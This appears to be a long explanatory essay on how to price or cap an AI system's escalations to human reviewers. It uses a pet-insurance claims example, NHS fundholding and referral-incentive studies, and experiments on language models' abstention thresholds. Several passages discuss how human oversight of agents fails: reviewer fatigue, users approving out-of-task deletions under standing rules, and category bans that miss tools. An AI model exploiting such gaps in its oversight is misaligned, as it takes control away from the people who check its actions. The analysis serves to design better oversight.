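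Dismissing an alert isn't necessarily a mistake. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to dismiss it. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the physicians surveyed said they dismissed alerts unread. When the researchers removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests those alerts had been taking up attention with little effect on decisions.

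If review gets worse with volume, escalating more actions can let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent and a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability per request, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer missed enough that 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was escalated, compared with 42% when only the riskiest 64% of actions were. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's testers don't resemble that reviewer because they caught so little from the start, so escalating to them would give little protection at any volume.

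An insurer could include fatigue in the price of deferral if it measured the effect. Suppose a clerk reviews 30 claims a day, and each additional claim lowers accuracy on all of them by 0.05 percentage points. One more claim then causes 30 × 0.0005 = 0.015 additional errors on average. If an error costs €200, that adds €3 to the price.

### How deferral changes the person's judgment

The break-even formula requires the clerk's accuracy on the claims the system passes to them. Simulations usually substitute the accuracy of people working without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested whether this substitution is safe with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients for acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read nine case descriptions and, for each case, decided separately whether to treat for pneumonia,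 heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, about half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of a model's predictions. The rest saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and deliberately hid some correct ones too, about 11% of the total. On the conditions where the model had a prediction to hide, the clinicians did as follows:

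| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still visible for other conditions may also have drawn their attention.

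Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience may therefore help, though the experienced group also differed in age and profession. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed, but it would not easily explain why only one kind of error increased.

If a similar effect lowered the clerk's accuracy from 97% to 95%, deferral would cost €20 instead of €16, and the threshold would drop from 0.92 to 0.90. The insurer should therefore measure both wrong payments and wrong refusals on claims that clerks know the system has deferred to them.

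### A price or a quota

A quota, or limit on the number of claims that go to clerks, implies a price, and the claims example shows how to calculate it. The expected saving from deferring a claim is the expected cost of acting minus the expected cost of deferring, which here is (1 − p) × €200 − €16. For five claims where p is 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the savings are €64, €34, €14, €4 and −€6.

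Suppose the clerk has room for k reviews. Deferring a claim saves the same amount whichever other claims the system defers. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that the best choice is to defer the k cases with the largest savings, or fewer if the savings reach zero first. With room for two reviews, the clerk should get the claims at 0.60 and 0.75. The smaller of their two savings, €34, is the *shadow price* of the quota, which is the amount the insurer would lose if it had room for one review fewer. An additional charge of between €14 and €34 per escalation would send the same two claims to the clerk. Each further review saves less than the one before, so the shadow price falls as capacity grows.

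The proof doesn't hold if one escalation slows or worsens the review of another. It also doesn't cover changing conditions, where a price and a quota differ most.

Suppose ten clerks can review a total of 320 claims a day. On an ordinary day, 300 claims fall below the threshold of 0.92, with probabilities spaced evenly between 0.77 and 0.92. A price of €16 then sends the clerks the same claims as a quota of 300. One day a batch of badly scanned invoices comes in, and 600 claims fall in that range.

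Under the quota, the clerks get the 300 claims below 0.845. The shadow price rises from zero to €15, the saving on a claim at 0.845, and the system settles the other 300 itself at an average loss of €7.50. Under the fixed price, all 600 go to the clerks, and 280 are still waiting at the end of the day. With only 20 spare reviews a day, the backlog takes 14 more working days to clear. If waiting costs €8 per claim per working day (€1 an hour, as before), the delay costs €16,800. Overtime at €60 an hour, €20 more than normal pay, would avoid the delay.

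| Response to the hard day | Claims sent to clerks | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quota of 300 | 300 | €2,250 in avoidable losses |
| Fixed price, no overtime | 600 | €16,800 in delay |
| Fixed price, 70 hours of overtime | 600 | €1,400 in extra pay |
| Price raised by €15 for the day | 300 | €2,250 in avoidable losses |

So a fixed price works better than a quota if the insurer can find more clerks quickly, and worse if it can't. A price that rises with the queue can match the quota, and some companies already do something similar. Wang, Liu and Wang mention that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staff are short.

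A quota has another advantage if the system must fill it every day, because the choice of claims then depends only on their ranking. Under a fixed price, 5 points of overconfidence would cost the insurer the €500 a day calculated earlier, but a quota of 300 would still select the right claims. But on an easy day, when only 100 claims are below 0.92, filling the quota sends clerks another 200 that the system should have settled.

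Neither method works well if the system can't rank the new cases. Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten stations it had not been trained on. A check that sends unfamiliar days to a person flagged every day at every station. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten, but only assuming that reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A quota would have kept the workload manageable, but there was no reliable way to choose which days to review.

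### A fixed list of irreversible actions

A third option is to list the actions that always go to a person, whatever the system's confidence. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the major agent platforms have independently adopted pauses before consequential actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software blocks some actions, allows harmless ones, and asks a person about the rest.

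The case for a list of actions that always require human review is strongest when a mistake is very expensive. If wrongly deleting a customer database costs €100,000 and a perfect review costs €10, the system should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is below one in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low would take about 30,000 similar cases without a mistake, and no insurer deletes that many databases. A list needs no such estimate, and it still applies when the system is overconfident or when someone has set the price of deferral too high.

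But a list only guarantees that a person sees the action. In Yan's experiment, one group of participants set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then tried to do things outside its task, they approved 67% of the requests they saw, while people who had to decide on every action approved 40%. For the permanent deletion of an old timesheet, the kind of action such a list is meant to catch, the approval rates were 59% and 35%.

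The comparison of approval rates is imperfect because participants who chose "never" for a category didn't see those requests. But even when all blocked actions are counted, the group with rules had a block rate about 20 percentage points lower. The study doesn't explain why, but setting a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

Software can also put an action in the wrong category. Yan used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions and simulated a ban on each category of action. The ban missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code the script contains. Broad categories avoid some of these misses, but they send the person more harmless requests, which brings back fatigue.

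A short list is therefore safer than a long one, with a price or a quota for everything else. For a few actions, an insurer may do better to remove the option to approve. Anthropic's automated checker, for instance, never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants that has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. The list also gets shorter when more actions can be undone. If the claims system holds each deletion for 30 days before making it permanent, a clerk doesn't have to approve every one in advance. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

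## What happened when doctors were charged for referrals

Health systems put a price on deferral long before anyone built an AI agent. In many countries, patients who need a specialist must see a family doctor first. That doctor, whom economists call a gatekeeper, either treats the patient or defers by referring them to a specialist, who knows more and costs more.

Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues (2003), in *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour*, describe the gatekeeping doctor as having two jobs, advising the patient and rationing care for whoever pays. Without an opposing incentive, the doctor has good reason to refer generously, because failing to refer a sick patient can have far worse consequences for the doctor than making an unnecessary referral. Since payers get the hospital's bill, they have tried to make doctors bear part of it, most often through *capitation*, a fixed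 sum per patient that leaves the doctor with some or all of the loss if care costs more.

### The fundholding experiment

Patients of England's National Health Service register with a general practice and need a referral from it for any non-emergency hospital care. From 1991, larger practices could volunteer to become *fundholders*. Each fundholder received an annual budget from the local health authority and used it to pay for certain kinds of elective (planned) surgery. The practice kept any money left over. The doctors couldn't pay it to themselves, but they could spend it on services for patients or on improving their building, which might raise its sale price. Overspending carried little risk, because the authority often covered the deficit and the practice didn't pay for operations costing more than £6,000. By 1997, more than half the population was registered with a fundholder.

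Dusheiko and colleagues model the doctor's decision as a threshold. Each patient would gain some benefit from surgery, and the doctor refers everyone whose benefit is above a certain level. The doctor cares about patients' benefit and also about the practice's income. Let p be what one more operation costs the practice, c the cost of the clinic visit, w the wait for surgery and r the rate at which waiting reduces the value of treatment. The practice does best by referring patients until the last one's benefit, discounted for the wait, just equals p + c. Leaving aside differences in how readily doctors refer, the threshold is

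(p + c) × e^(rw)

If the price p rises, the threshold for referral rises, and the doctor stops referring the patients with the least to gain. The model assumes the price doesn't change the doctor's estimate of the benefit, which the study didn't measure.

Practices outside the scheme also faced a price, but a tiny one. The health authority paid for their patients' operations out of a fund shared by about 100 practices, so each additional operation left a little less for all of them. If they shared the cost equally, a £1,000 operation cost the referring practice £10, compared with £1,000 for a fundholder.

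A new government announced in December 1997 that it would abolish fundholding, and did so in April 1999. Groups of practices, typically about 21 to a group, took over the budgets, so the same operation now cost every practice about £48. Abolition was a better experiment than the scheme's introduction because it applied to all fundholders. Practices had chosen whether to join, and those that did may already have been less inclined to refer.

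### Before and after abolition

Dusheiko and colleagues followed 7,105 practices for the last two years of fundholding and the first two years after it. They used *difference in differences*, which compares the change among fundholders with the change among other practices over the same period. Lasting differences between the two groups cancel out, and so do national trends that affect both equally.

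In 1997/8, fundholders had 3.44 fewer elective admissions per 1,000 patients than other practices, after adjustment for characteristics such as patients' age and local deprivation. By 2000/1, when every practice worked under the same rules, the gap was 1.48. The difference of 1.96, or 57% of the original gap, is the estimated effect of the incentive. Dusheiko and colleagues attribute the remaining 43% to the kind of practice that had volunteered. Comparing the two groups only in 1997/8 would therefore have overstated the incentive's effect by three quarters.

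The average practice had about 61.5 elective admissions per 1,000 patients, so the incentive lowered fundholders' admissions by roughly 3.2%, or 3.3% when the researchers estimated the effect separately for each year's entrants. For a practice with 6,000 patients, that means about 12 fewer admissions a year out of 370. The reduction was 6.2% among practices that joined in the first four waves and 1.2% among those that joined in the last three.

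The published version of the study, *The effect of financial incentives on gatekeeping doctors* (2006), measured the rise in admissions after fundholding was abolished and gave a somewhat larger figure. Abolition raised former fundholders' admissions for the operations they had paid for by 3.5% to 5.1%, and by around 8% among those who had joined the scheme early.

Fundholders didn't pay for emergency admissions, so the price should have had no direct effect on those admissions, and the researchers found none. If fundholders' patients had been getting healthier or sicker for some other reason, emergency admissions would probably have changed too. The result also suggests that doctors weren't avoiding the charge by having planned operations admitted as emergencies. When the 2006 paper repeated the comparison using elective operations outside the scheme instead of emergencies, the estimated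 effect was 4.9% rather than 3.5%.

Dusheiko and colleagues conclude that at least part of the change was real, though record-keeping could explain some of it. Fundholders had reason to complain when a hospital billed them for too many operations but not when it billed them for too few, so their recorded admissions may have been too low. That bias would have disappeared as soon as fundholding ended, but the gap kept closing into the second year.

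Patients waited 110 days on average, so a referral made in one year often led to a bill in the next. As abolition approached, a fundholder could delay operations until they were almost free, or save more because it could keep its surplus for another four years. Relative to other practices, fundholders' admissions fell slightly in the last year before abolition, rose by more than that in the first year after it, and rose again in the second. The main estimate therefore compares the years furthest from abolition.

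The response was modest, considering that an operation cost a fundholder about a hundred times as much as it cost another practice. Soft budgets and restrictions on the surplus probably weakened the incentive. The researchers also looked for a response to the small shared price. It should have been stronger where fewer practices shared a budget, but they found no statistically significant effect.

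Admissions most likely fell because doctors referred fewer patients, but this is an inference, since the study counted admissions and not referrals. Its model assumes that hospitals admit everyone a doctor refers.

### Inflating the budget first

The health authority based a new fundholder's budget on the operations its patients had had just before it joined, so each extra operation in that period increased the practice's budget for years. In *Do doctors respond to financial incentives?*, Croxson, Propper and Perkins (2001) found that practices responded by raising their hospital activity before they entered the scheme, and that activity fell again in the first year of fundholding. Their data covered 58 practices in one health authority.

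Suppose a practice normally sends 300 patients a year for surgery but sends 315 in the year that sets its budget. It can then go back to 300 and keep the price of 15 operations every year, without refusing anyone who would have had surgery before. In a study of practices entering the scheme, this return to normal would look like an effect of the price on referrals. Dusheiko and colleagues avoid this problem by studying the end of the scheme.

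The pet insurer could make the same mistake with a quota. If it sets next year's limit on escalations at this year's level, the team that runs the claims system has a reason to let escalations rise this year.

### Payments that raised referrals

Ontario changed how it paid family doctors without charging them for referrals, and referrals went up. From 2006, doctors could move from being paid mainly a fee for each service to being paid mainly by capitation, a fixed amount for each patient. Medical Xpress' *How family physicians are paid is linked to their rate of referral* (2018) describes a study in which Sisira Sarma and colleagues looked at doctors who switched between 2005 and 2013. Their referrals rose by 5 to 8% a year relative to those of doctors who didn't switch, and the cost of referrals was 7 to 9% higher. Sarma's team didn't know why, or whether the additional referrals were necessary.

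The break-even formula suggests one reason. A doctor who earns a fee for treating a patient loses it by referring that patient elsewhere. The fee is paid whether or not the treatment works, so it raises the rewards for acting rightly and wrongly by the same amount. This changes the threshold exactly as a referral charge of the same size would. Capitation removes the fee and so, in effect, removes that charge. An insurer that paid its software supplier for each claim settled automatically would also be charging for escalation, whatever it instructed the model to do.

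Data from Ontario in 2019 fit this explanation. *Association between primary care physicians' practice models and referral rates to specialists* (Rahman, Kirkwood and colleagues, 2025) compared referral rates among 9,301 family doctors, who had 11.8 million patients between them. Doctors working alone for fees referred 28 to 29% less than doctors in Family Health Teams, where pay is mostly capitation or salary and nurses, dietitians and others share the work. The researchers had expected the teams to refer less. But a comparison at one point in time can't isolate the effect of payment, because doctors choose how they practise, and that sort of choice accounted for 43% of the fundholding gap.

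Paying doctors for something other than referrals can also raise referrals. Winpenny, Miani and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the effectiveness and efficiency of outpatient services*, reviewed 183 studies of ways to manage referrals, six of them on financial incentives. Fundholding had reduced referrals slightly. A later British scheme that paid practices for managing chronic disease seemed to increase some referrals. For example, more patients went to a diabetic clinic after the scheme tightened its blood sugar targets. The review included only six studies of incentives and didn't grade their quality.

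*The impact of Croatia's 2013 Primary Care Payment Reform* (Prenđa Trupec, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger fall in referrals, but on much weaker evidence. It covers one rural practice with two doctors, before and after Croatia began rewarding lower referral rates. Hospital referrals per patient fell from 1.43 to 0.59 a year for one doctor and from 1.11 to 0.56 for the other. The study had no comparison group, the practice had helped to design the reform, and the same reform paid doctors for doing more procedures themselves. The researchers present the result as a source of hypotheses, which seems right.

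Winpenny and colleagues found more promise in letting family doctors ask a specialist by phone or email than in charging for referrals. Many patients then didn't need a hospital appointment. In one study, 88% of these consultations ended without a hospital visit, and the share of inappropriate referrals fell from 25% to 10%. The equivalent for the claims system would be to send the clerk one short question instead of the whole claim.

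### Were necessary referrals lost?

Even if the price reduced referrals, it did not necessarily cause under-referral. Under-referral means keeping patients whom the doctor should have referred, given the true costs, and the number of admissions can't establish that.

The threshold model also allows the opposite conclusion. A practice that pays £10 toward a £1,000 operation will refer some patients whose benefit is worth less than £1,000. If its doctors value patients' benefit as highly as the payer does, charging the practice the full £1,000 corrects the over-referral, and the lost operations weren't worth their cost. If the doctors give patients' benefit less weight than the practice's income, the full price raises the threshold too far, and some patients miss surgery they should have had. Admissions fall in both cases, and Dusheiko and colleagues didn't measure the effect on patients' health.

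Research on cancer comes closer to measuring harm. English family doctors who suspect cancer can request an urgent specialist appointment, which should take place within two weeks under a target introduced in 2000. According to *The effect of local hospital waiting times on GP referrals*, 38% of cancer diagnoses in 2016 came through this route. In *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*, Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015) followed 215,284 people with cancer for up to four years. They grouped the patients' practices by the number of urgent referrals each practice made and the share of its cancer cases found that way.

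| Practice's use of urgent referral | Share of patients | Risk of death relative to the middle group | Estimated deaths within four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37% | 1.07 | 52% |
| Intermediate | 47% | 1.00 | 49% |
| High | 16% | 0.96 | 47% |

If low use of referral caused the difference, about 2,400 more patients in the first group might have been alive after four years. But that cause is far from certain. Practices that refer a lot may also be better in other ways. Earlier diagnosis also lengthens the measured time from diagnosis to death, even when it doesn't change the date of death. Breast cancer, for which England has a screening programme, showed no association.

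Patients' mortality did not depend on what share of a practice's urgent referrals turned out to be cancer. It was the same in the third of practices with the lowest share, typically 8%, as in the third with the highest, typically 17%. So an insurer shouldn't judge its claims system by the share of escalated claims that needed a clerk, because that share can be high even when the system wrongly settles many other claims.

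A later national study by Thomas Round and colleagues supports the link with survival. As quoted in the medical magazine Pulse, they found lower mortality in high-referring practices for the four most common cancers, and attributed much of the reduction to diagnosis at an earlier stage, except in colorectal cancer. Early cancers are easier to treat, which makes a real benefit more plausible. However, the economic effects of referring more people still need study, according to a summary by NIHR, a British funder of health research, so it remains unclear how much practices should increase referrals.

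*Concordance with urgent referral guidelines* (Wiering, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) examined 48,715 patients with a warning sign, such as a breast lump or difficulty swallowing, for which the guidelines recommend urgent referral. Doctors urgently referred only 40% of them within two weeks. Of the 29,045 others, 3.6% were diagnosed with cancer within a year, as were 9.5% of those with iron-deficiency anaemia.

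The guidelines aim to catch symptoms that carry at least a 3% risk of cancer. By Chow's rule, this threshold implies that missing a cancer is about 33 times as bad as making a referral, assuming the specialist never misses one. As a group, the patients who weren't referred had a risk above 3%. Some of them may have reached a specialist by a slower route, and doctors may have had good reasons in many cases, but it is hard to believe that doctors had correctly identified which patients were safe not to refer.

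Neither the cancer research nor the guideline study examined a charge for referring. Together with the evidence on fundholding, they show that a price can reduce elective admissions and that cancer patients fare worse at practices that refer less. Nobody has examined both relationships in the same patients. The claim that fundholding harmed people by suppressing necessary referrals is therefore an inference, and it requires a fairly large step from planned surgery to suspected cancer.

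A laboratory experiment can connect price and need directly, because the experimenter decides who is ill. In *Referrals in Healthcare Markets*, Waibel and Wiesen (2016) had participants play family doctors whose patients had either a minor or a severe illness. The doctor could pay for a careful diagnosis and then treat or refer the patient. Family doctors could cure only the minor illness, while specialists could cure both at a higher cost. Both kinds of doctor received a fixed sum per patient and bore their own treatment costs. The experiment varied the fee specialists paid for each referral.

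With no fee, the participants treated both kinds of patient themselves, so severely ill patients missed the care they needed. With a high fee, they referred nearly everyone. A medium fee was the most efficient. The published version, *An experiment on referrals in health care* (Waibel and Wiesen, 2021), reports that the medium fee mainly changed the decisions of participants who had shown little altruism in a separate task, while the high fee raised referrals regardless of altruism. The fee had no significant effect on how much effort participants put into diagnosis.

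This is good evidence that, at least in a simple game, payment can cause under-referral and a subsidy can correct it. It provides little evidence of how often real doctors, who risk a complaint or a lawsuit, keep patients they should refer.

Keating, Landon and Ayanian (2004) surveyed 619 generalists in Minnesota, and 26% reported pressure to limit referrals. Doctors who received direct income from capitation were more likely to report it. The survey shows that many doctors noticed the incentive, but it doesn't show that patients lost care, because a doctor can feel pressure and still refer everyone who needs it.

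### Paying a gatekeeper for good decisions

The payer's basic difficulty is that it sees only the bill, not the patient. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) studies this problem using a gatekeeper who diagnoses each customer's problem and either attempts it or passes it to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed on harder problems, and the best rule is again to refer those above a threshold of difficulty. But the firm can't observe how hard each problem is or how able the gatekeeper is, so it has to base pay on something it can count. Shumsky and Pinker found that a bonus based only on the referral rate doesn't always produce the best decisions, and that the firm may also need to pay for the number of customers served.

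A referral target controls how many patients a doctor refers, but the choice of patients depends on the doctor's skill and conscience. Suppose 20 of a doctor's 100 patients need a specialist, and the payer offers a bonus for referring exactly 20. A doctor who examines everyone carefully and refers the right 20 gets the bonus, but so does one who refers the first 20 to arrive.

*Contracting with sequential care providers* (Grepperud and Pedersen, 2024) analyzes a chain of three providers, such as a family doctor, a hospital and a rehabilitation centre. Each cares about patients to some extent, but less than the public payer does. Good work early in the chain lowers the next provider's costs. If the payer gives each provider only a fixed budget or a fixed price per patient, providers keep their own costs down but neglect quality that would mainly save money for someone else. They may also admit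 too many or too few patients.

The best cost-based contract in this model combines a fixed budget, a charge based on later providers' treatment costs, and an adjustment for the provider's own costs. It is still imperfect because sharing a provider's costs weakens the incentive to save. Only providers who fully valued patients' benefit would reach the ideal outcome.

Charging for later costs, unlike a flat charge per referral, gives an AI system a reason to prepare the case well. If the pet insurer deducts €20 for every escalation, the system gains nothing by preparing the claim well. If the deduction is instead the cost of the clerk's time, a clear summary that marks the doubtful line of the invoice costs less than a bare "please review". The insurer would still have to count the errors in claims that the system keeps, or the cheapest policy would be to escalate nothing.

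### Limits on how much a referral can cost a doctor

According to the Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Requirements for Physician Incentive Plans* (1996), the US Congress in 1986 banned hospitals and prepaid health plans from paying doctors to reduce services to patients in the public programs Medicare and Medicaid. It postponed the ban, then repealed it for prepaid plans in 1990, before it had taken effect, and called for rules to regulate such payments instead.

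Plans used several methods at the time. Some held back part of a doctor's pay and returned it only if referral costs stayed within budget. Others paid a bonus for low referral costs, or paid the doctor a fixed amount per patient (capitation) that also had to cover referrals.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physician incentive plans* currently forbids certain health plans from making any specific payment to a doctor for limiting medically necessary services to an individual patient. A plan may reward a doctor for low referral costs overall, but it can't pay the doctor to withhold a scan that a particular patient needs.

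The rules also limit how much risk a doctor can carry without insurance. A doctor is at "substantial financial risk" if more than 25% of their maximum possible pay from the plan depends on referrals. The plan must then provide insurance against large losses and survey current patients and those who left in the past year about access and quality. Doctors and groups with more than 25,000 patients are exempt because a few very expensive cases affect them less.

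For a doctor who could earn at most $200,000, the threshold is $50,000. If referral costs run $80,000 over the allocated amount, insurance for total losses must cover 90% of the $30,000 above the threshold, so the doctor would bear at most $53,000 instead of $80,000. Plans can instead insure each patient's costs separately, with a limit that starts at $6,000 for the smallest practices. England's £6,000 ceiling on the cost of an operation had a similar effect.

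These limits matter most for patients whose care is already expensive. Without them, a doctor who has used up the budget would pay the full price of every further referral, however urgent. The rules show that regulators took this danger seriously, but not how often it occurred. The 25% figure is a legal threshold, and there is no reason to copy it into a reward for an AI system. The surveys are easier to adapt because they are a way to look for harm among people who didn't get a referral and may have left the plan.

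### From doctors to models

The comparison with AI holds best for the structure of the decision. A doctor and a claims system both judge cases that the payer can't examine one by one, and both have a cheaper option that is sometimes wrong. In both settings, the price may be hidden in a payment for something else, people can inflate the baseline used to set a quota, and the errors are among the cases that nobody passed on. If escalations fall after an insurer raises the price, the insurer still doesn't know whether the change was harmful, just as Dusheiko and colleagues couldn't tell from admissions. To find out, it has to check claims the system settled itself.

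A charge affects a model differently, though. A fundholding practice kept its surplus, and its doctors could weigh that money against a patient's interests in each decision. A model in training does not keep its reward; the training algorithm uses it to adjust the model's parameters so that higher-reward decisions become more likely. When the government removed the price, former fundholders' admissions rose within two years. But if an insurer removes the €20 charge after training, the model will keep deferring as rarely as before until someone changes its training or instructions.

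For the same reason, the small effect of fundholding in England doesn't help to predict how a model would respond to a charge for deferring. Doctors are also guided by professional standards and concern for patients, and in England a health authority often paid off their deficits. A model has only the dispositions it acquired in training, and training can apply the charge to millions of decisions without exception. The model's response could be much larger than 3%, or much smaller if the reward for correct decisions outweighs the charge.

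A price stated only in an instruction works differently again, because the model receives no money and its parameters don't change. Whether the model defers less when the prompt mentions a €20 charge depends on what it learned earlier about following such statements.

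## Testing whether a model responds to a stated price

An insurer that writes "each escalation costs €20" into the prompt can test whether the model responds to the price by running the same claims at several prices. The test has to measure the model's confidence separately and compare its decisions with the break-even threshold at each price. Counting escalations isn't enough, because some models defer more whenever a prompt mentions deferring, whatever the price, and a model can defer the right number of claims but choose the wrong ones.

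### The procedure

The tester needs cases with known answers, such as a few hundred claims that clerks have already settled. The model must first answer all of them with no option to defer and state its confidence in each answer, because a price can affect any confidence measured later. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given figure. The probabilities it gave to the possible answers during that run reflected the instruction, so the researchers relied on the confidence they had measured beforehand.

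Next, the tester adds the option to defer, states a price, and repeats the run at several prices, keeping the rest of the wording the same. A model that follows the price defers more as the penalty for errors rises and less as the price of deferring rises. Its individual decisions should also be consistent across thresholds. If the model declines to settle a claim when the threshold is 50%, it shouldn't settle the same claim when the threshold is 90%, unless the new threshold has changed its confidence. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) uses this consistency check, which works even if the tester doesn't know how confident the model is.

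A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it defers half the time. To find it, the tester states the probability of being right in the prompt and varies it. Suppose the claims system escalates 80% of claims when the stated accuracy is 60%, and 20% when it is 90%. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at an accuracy of 75%, which is the break-even threshold when an error costs four times as much as a review. If the tester then changes the prompt so that an error costs ten times as much as a review, the crossing point should move to 90%. If it stays at 75%, the model's threshold is fixed and matched the first price only by coincidence.

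Finally, the tester can ask the model for its best guess on every claim it deferred. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this to see how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong.

### Thresholds before anyone states a price

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit thresholds of eight models in this way, with 250 cases per condition and no mention of costs.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
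|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A figure over 100% means the fitted line never falls to one half. The figures are rough because a straight line fits some models badly, and a few models escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones.

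A model's size doesn't predict its threshold for acting. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while GPT-5-mini's is 38 points lower than that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. An insurer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could go from escalating most claims to settling most of them without changing the prompt.

Confidence doesn't predict the threshold either. Four of the models, including the cautious Mixtral 8x7B and the bold Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated their accuracy in at least three quarters of the conditions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini, at opposite ends of the table, mostly underestimated theirs.

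None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt gave no costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and counted how many decisions matched the 75% rule. They also varied how much reasoning the models could write out before deciding.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
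| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor a stated cost helped Qwen much alone. With reasoning but no stated cost, its predictions improved, but it escalated less and so acted on too many doubtful cases. With both, it could work through the comparison between acting and escalating. The reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition, so the exact gains are uncertain, but improvements of 17 points for one model and 22 for the other are unlikely to be due to chance.

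### Penalties for wrong answers

Wang and colleagues found that models barely responded to a stated price. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (extremely hard questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The prompt stated an error penalty λ of up to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

The models kept answering almost everything, even on the hardest test. For penalties of 10 or more on that test, only 19% of GPT-5-nano's decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Adding an instruction to use this confidence when deciding whether to abstain made hardly any difference. The models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, so increased confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering.

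In an earlier experiment, reported in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models that they would lose a point for a wrong answer and score zero for a right answer or a refusal. Refusing was therefore always at least as good as answering, but on GPQA the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. This suggests that the models could do the arithmetic but failed to apply it while also working out an answer and judging their own confidence.

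Splitting those jobs into separate calls to the model helped when the penalty for errors was high. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, GPT-4o's average score on GPQA rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt helped little. When the penalty was low, separate calls made the models too cautious, and the average score across six models fell slightly.

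The reward for abstaining seems to have more effect than the penalty for an error. Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, asks for a confidence figure, announces the payoffs and adds five principles about honesty and evidence. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", GPT-5-mini answered 56% of a set of factual questions and got 64% of those right. Without the payoffs, coverage rose to 76% and selective accuracy fell to 57%. Zong and colleagues then multiplied each payoff by 100 in turn:

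| Right / wrong / abstain | Break-even threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

The larger error penalty had almost no effect, though it should have stopped nearly all answers. The larger abstention reward had some effect, but far too little. When abstaining earned 40 times as much as being right, the model still gave 68% of the right answers it had.

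Moon found that even changing the reward for abstaining can make little difference once the prompt makes abstaining easy. The study tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right was above the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and 5.5 points without it. In the worst case, a model abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions.

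If an insurer adds a price and an escalation option to the prompt in the same edit, it can learn very little about the effect of the price from a jump in escalations, because the option alone may have caused it. The insurer should add the option first, then vary the price.

### Charges for asking an expert

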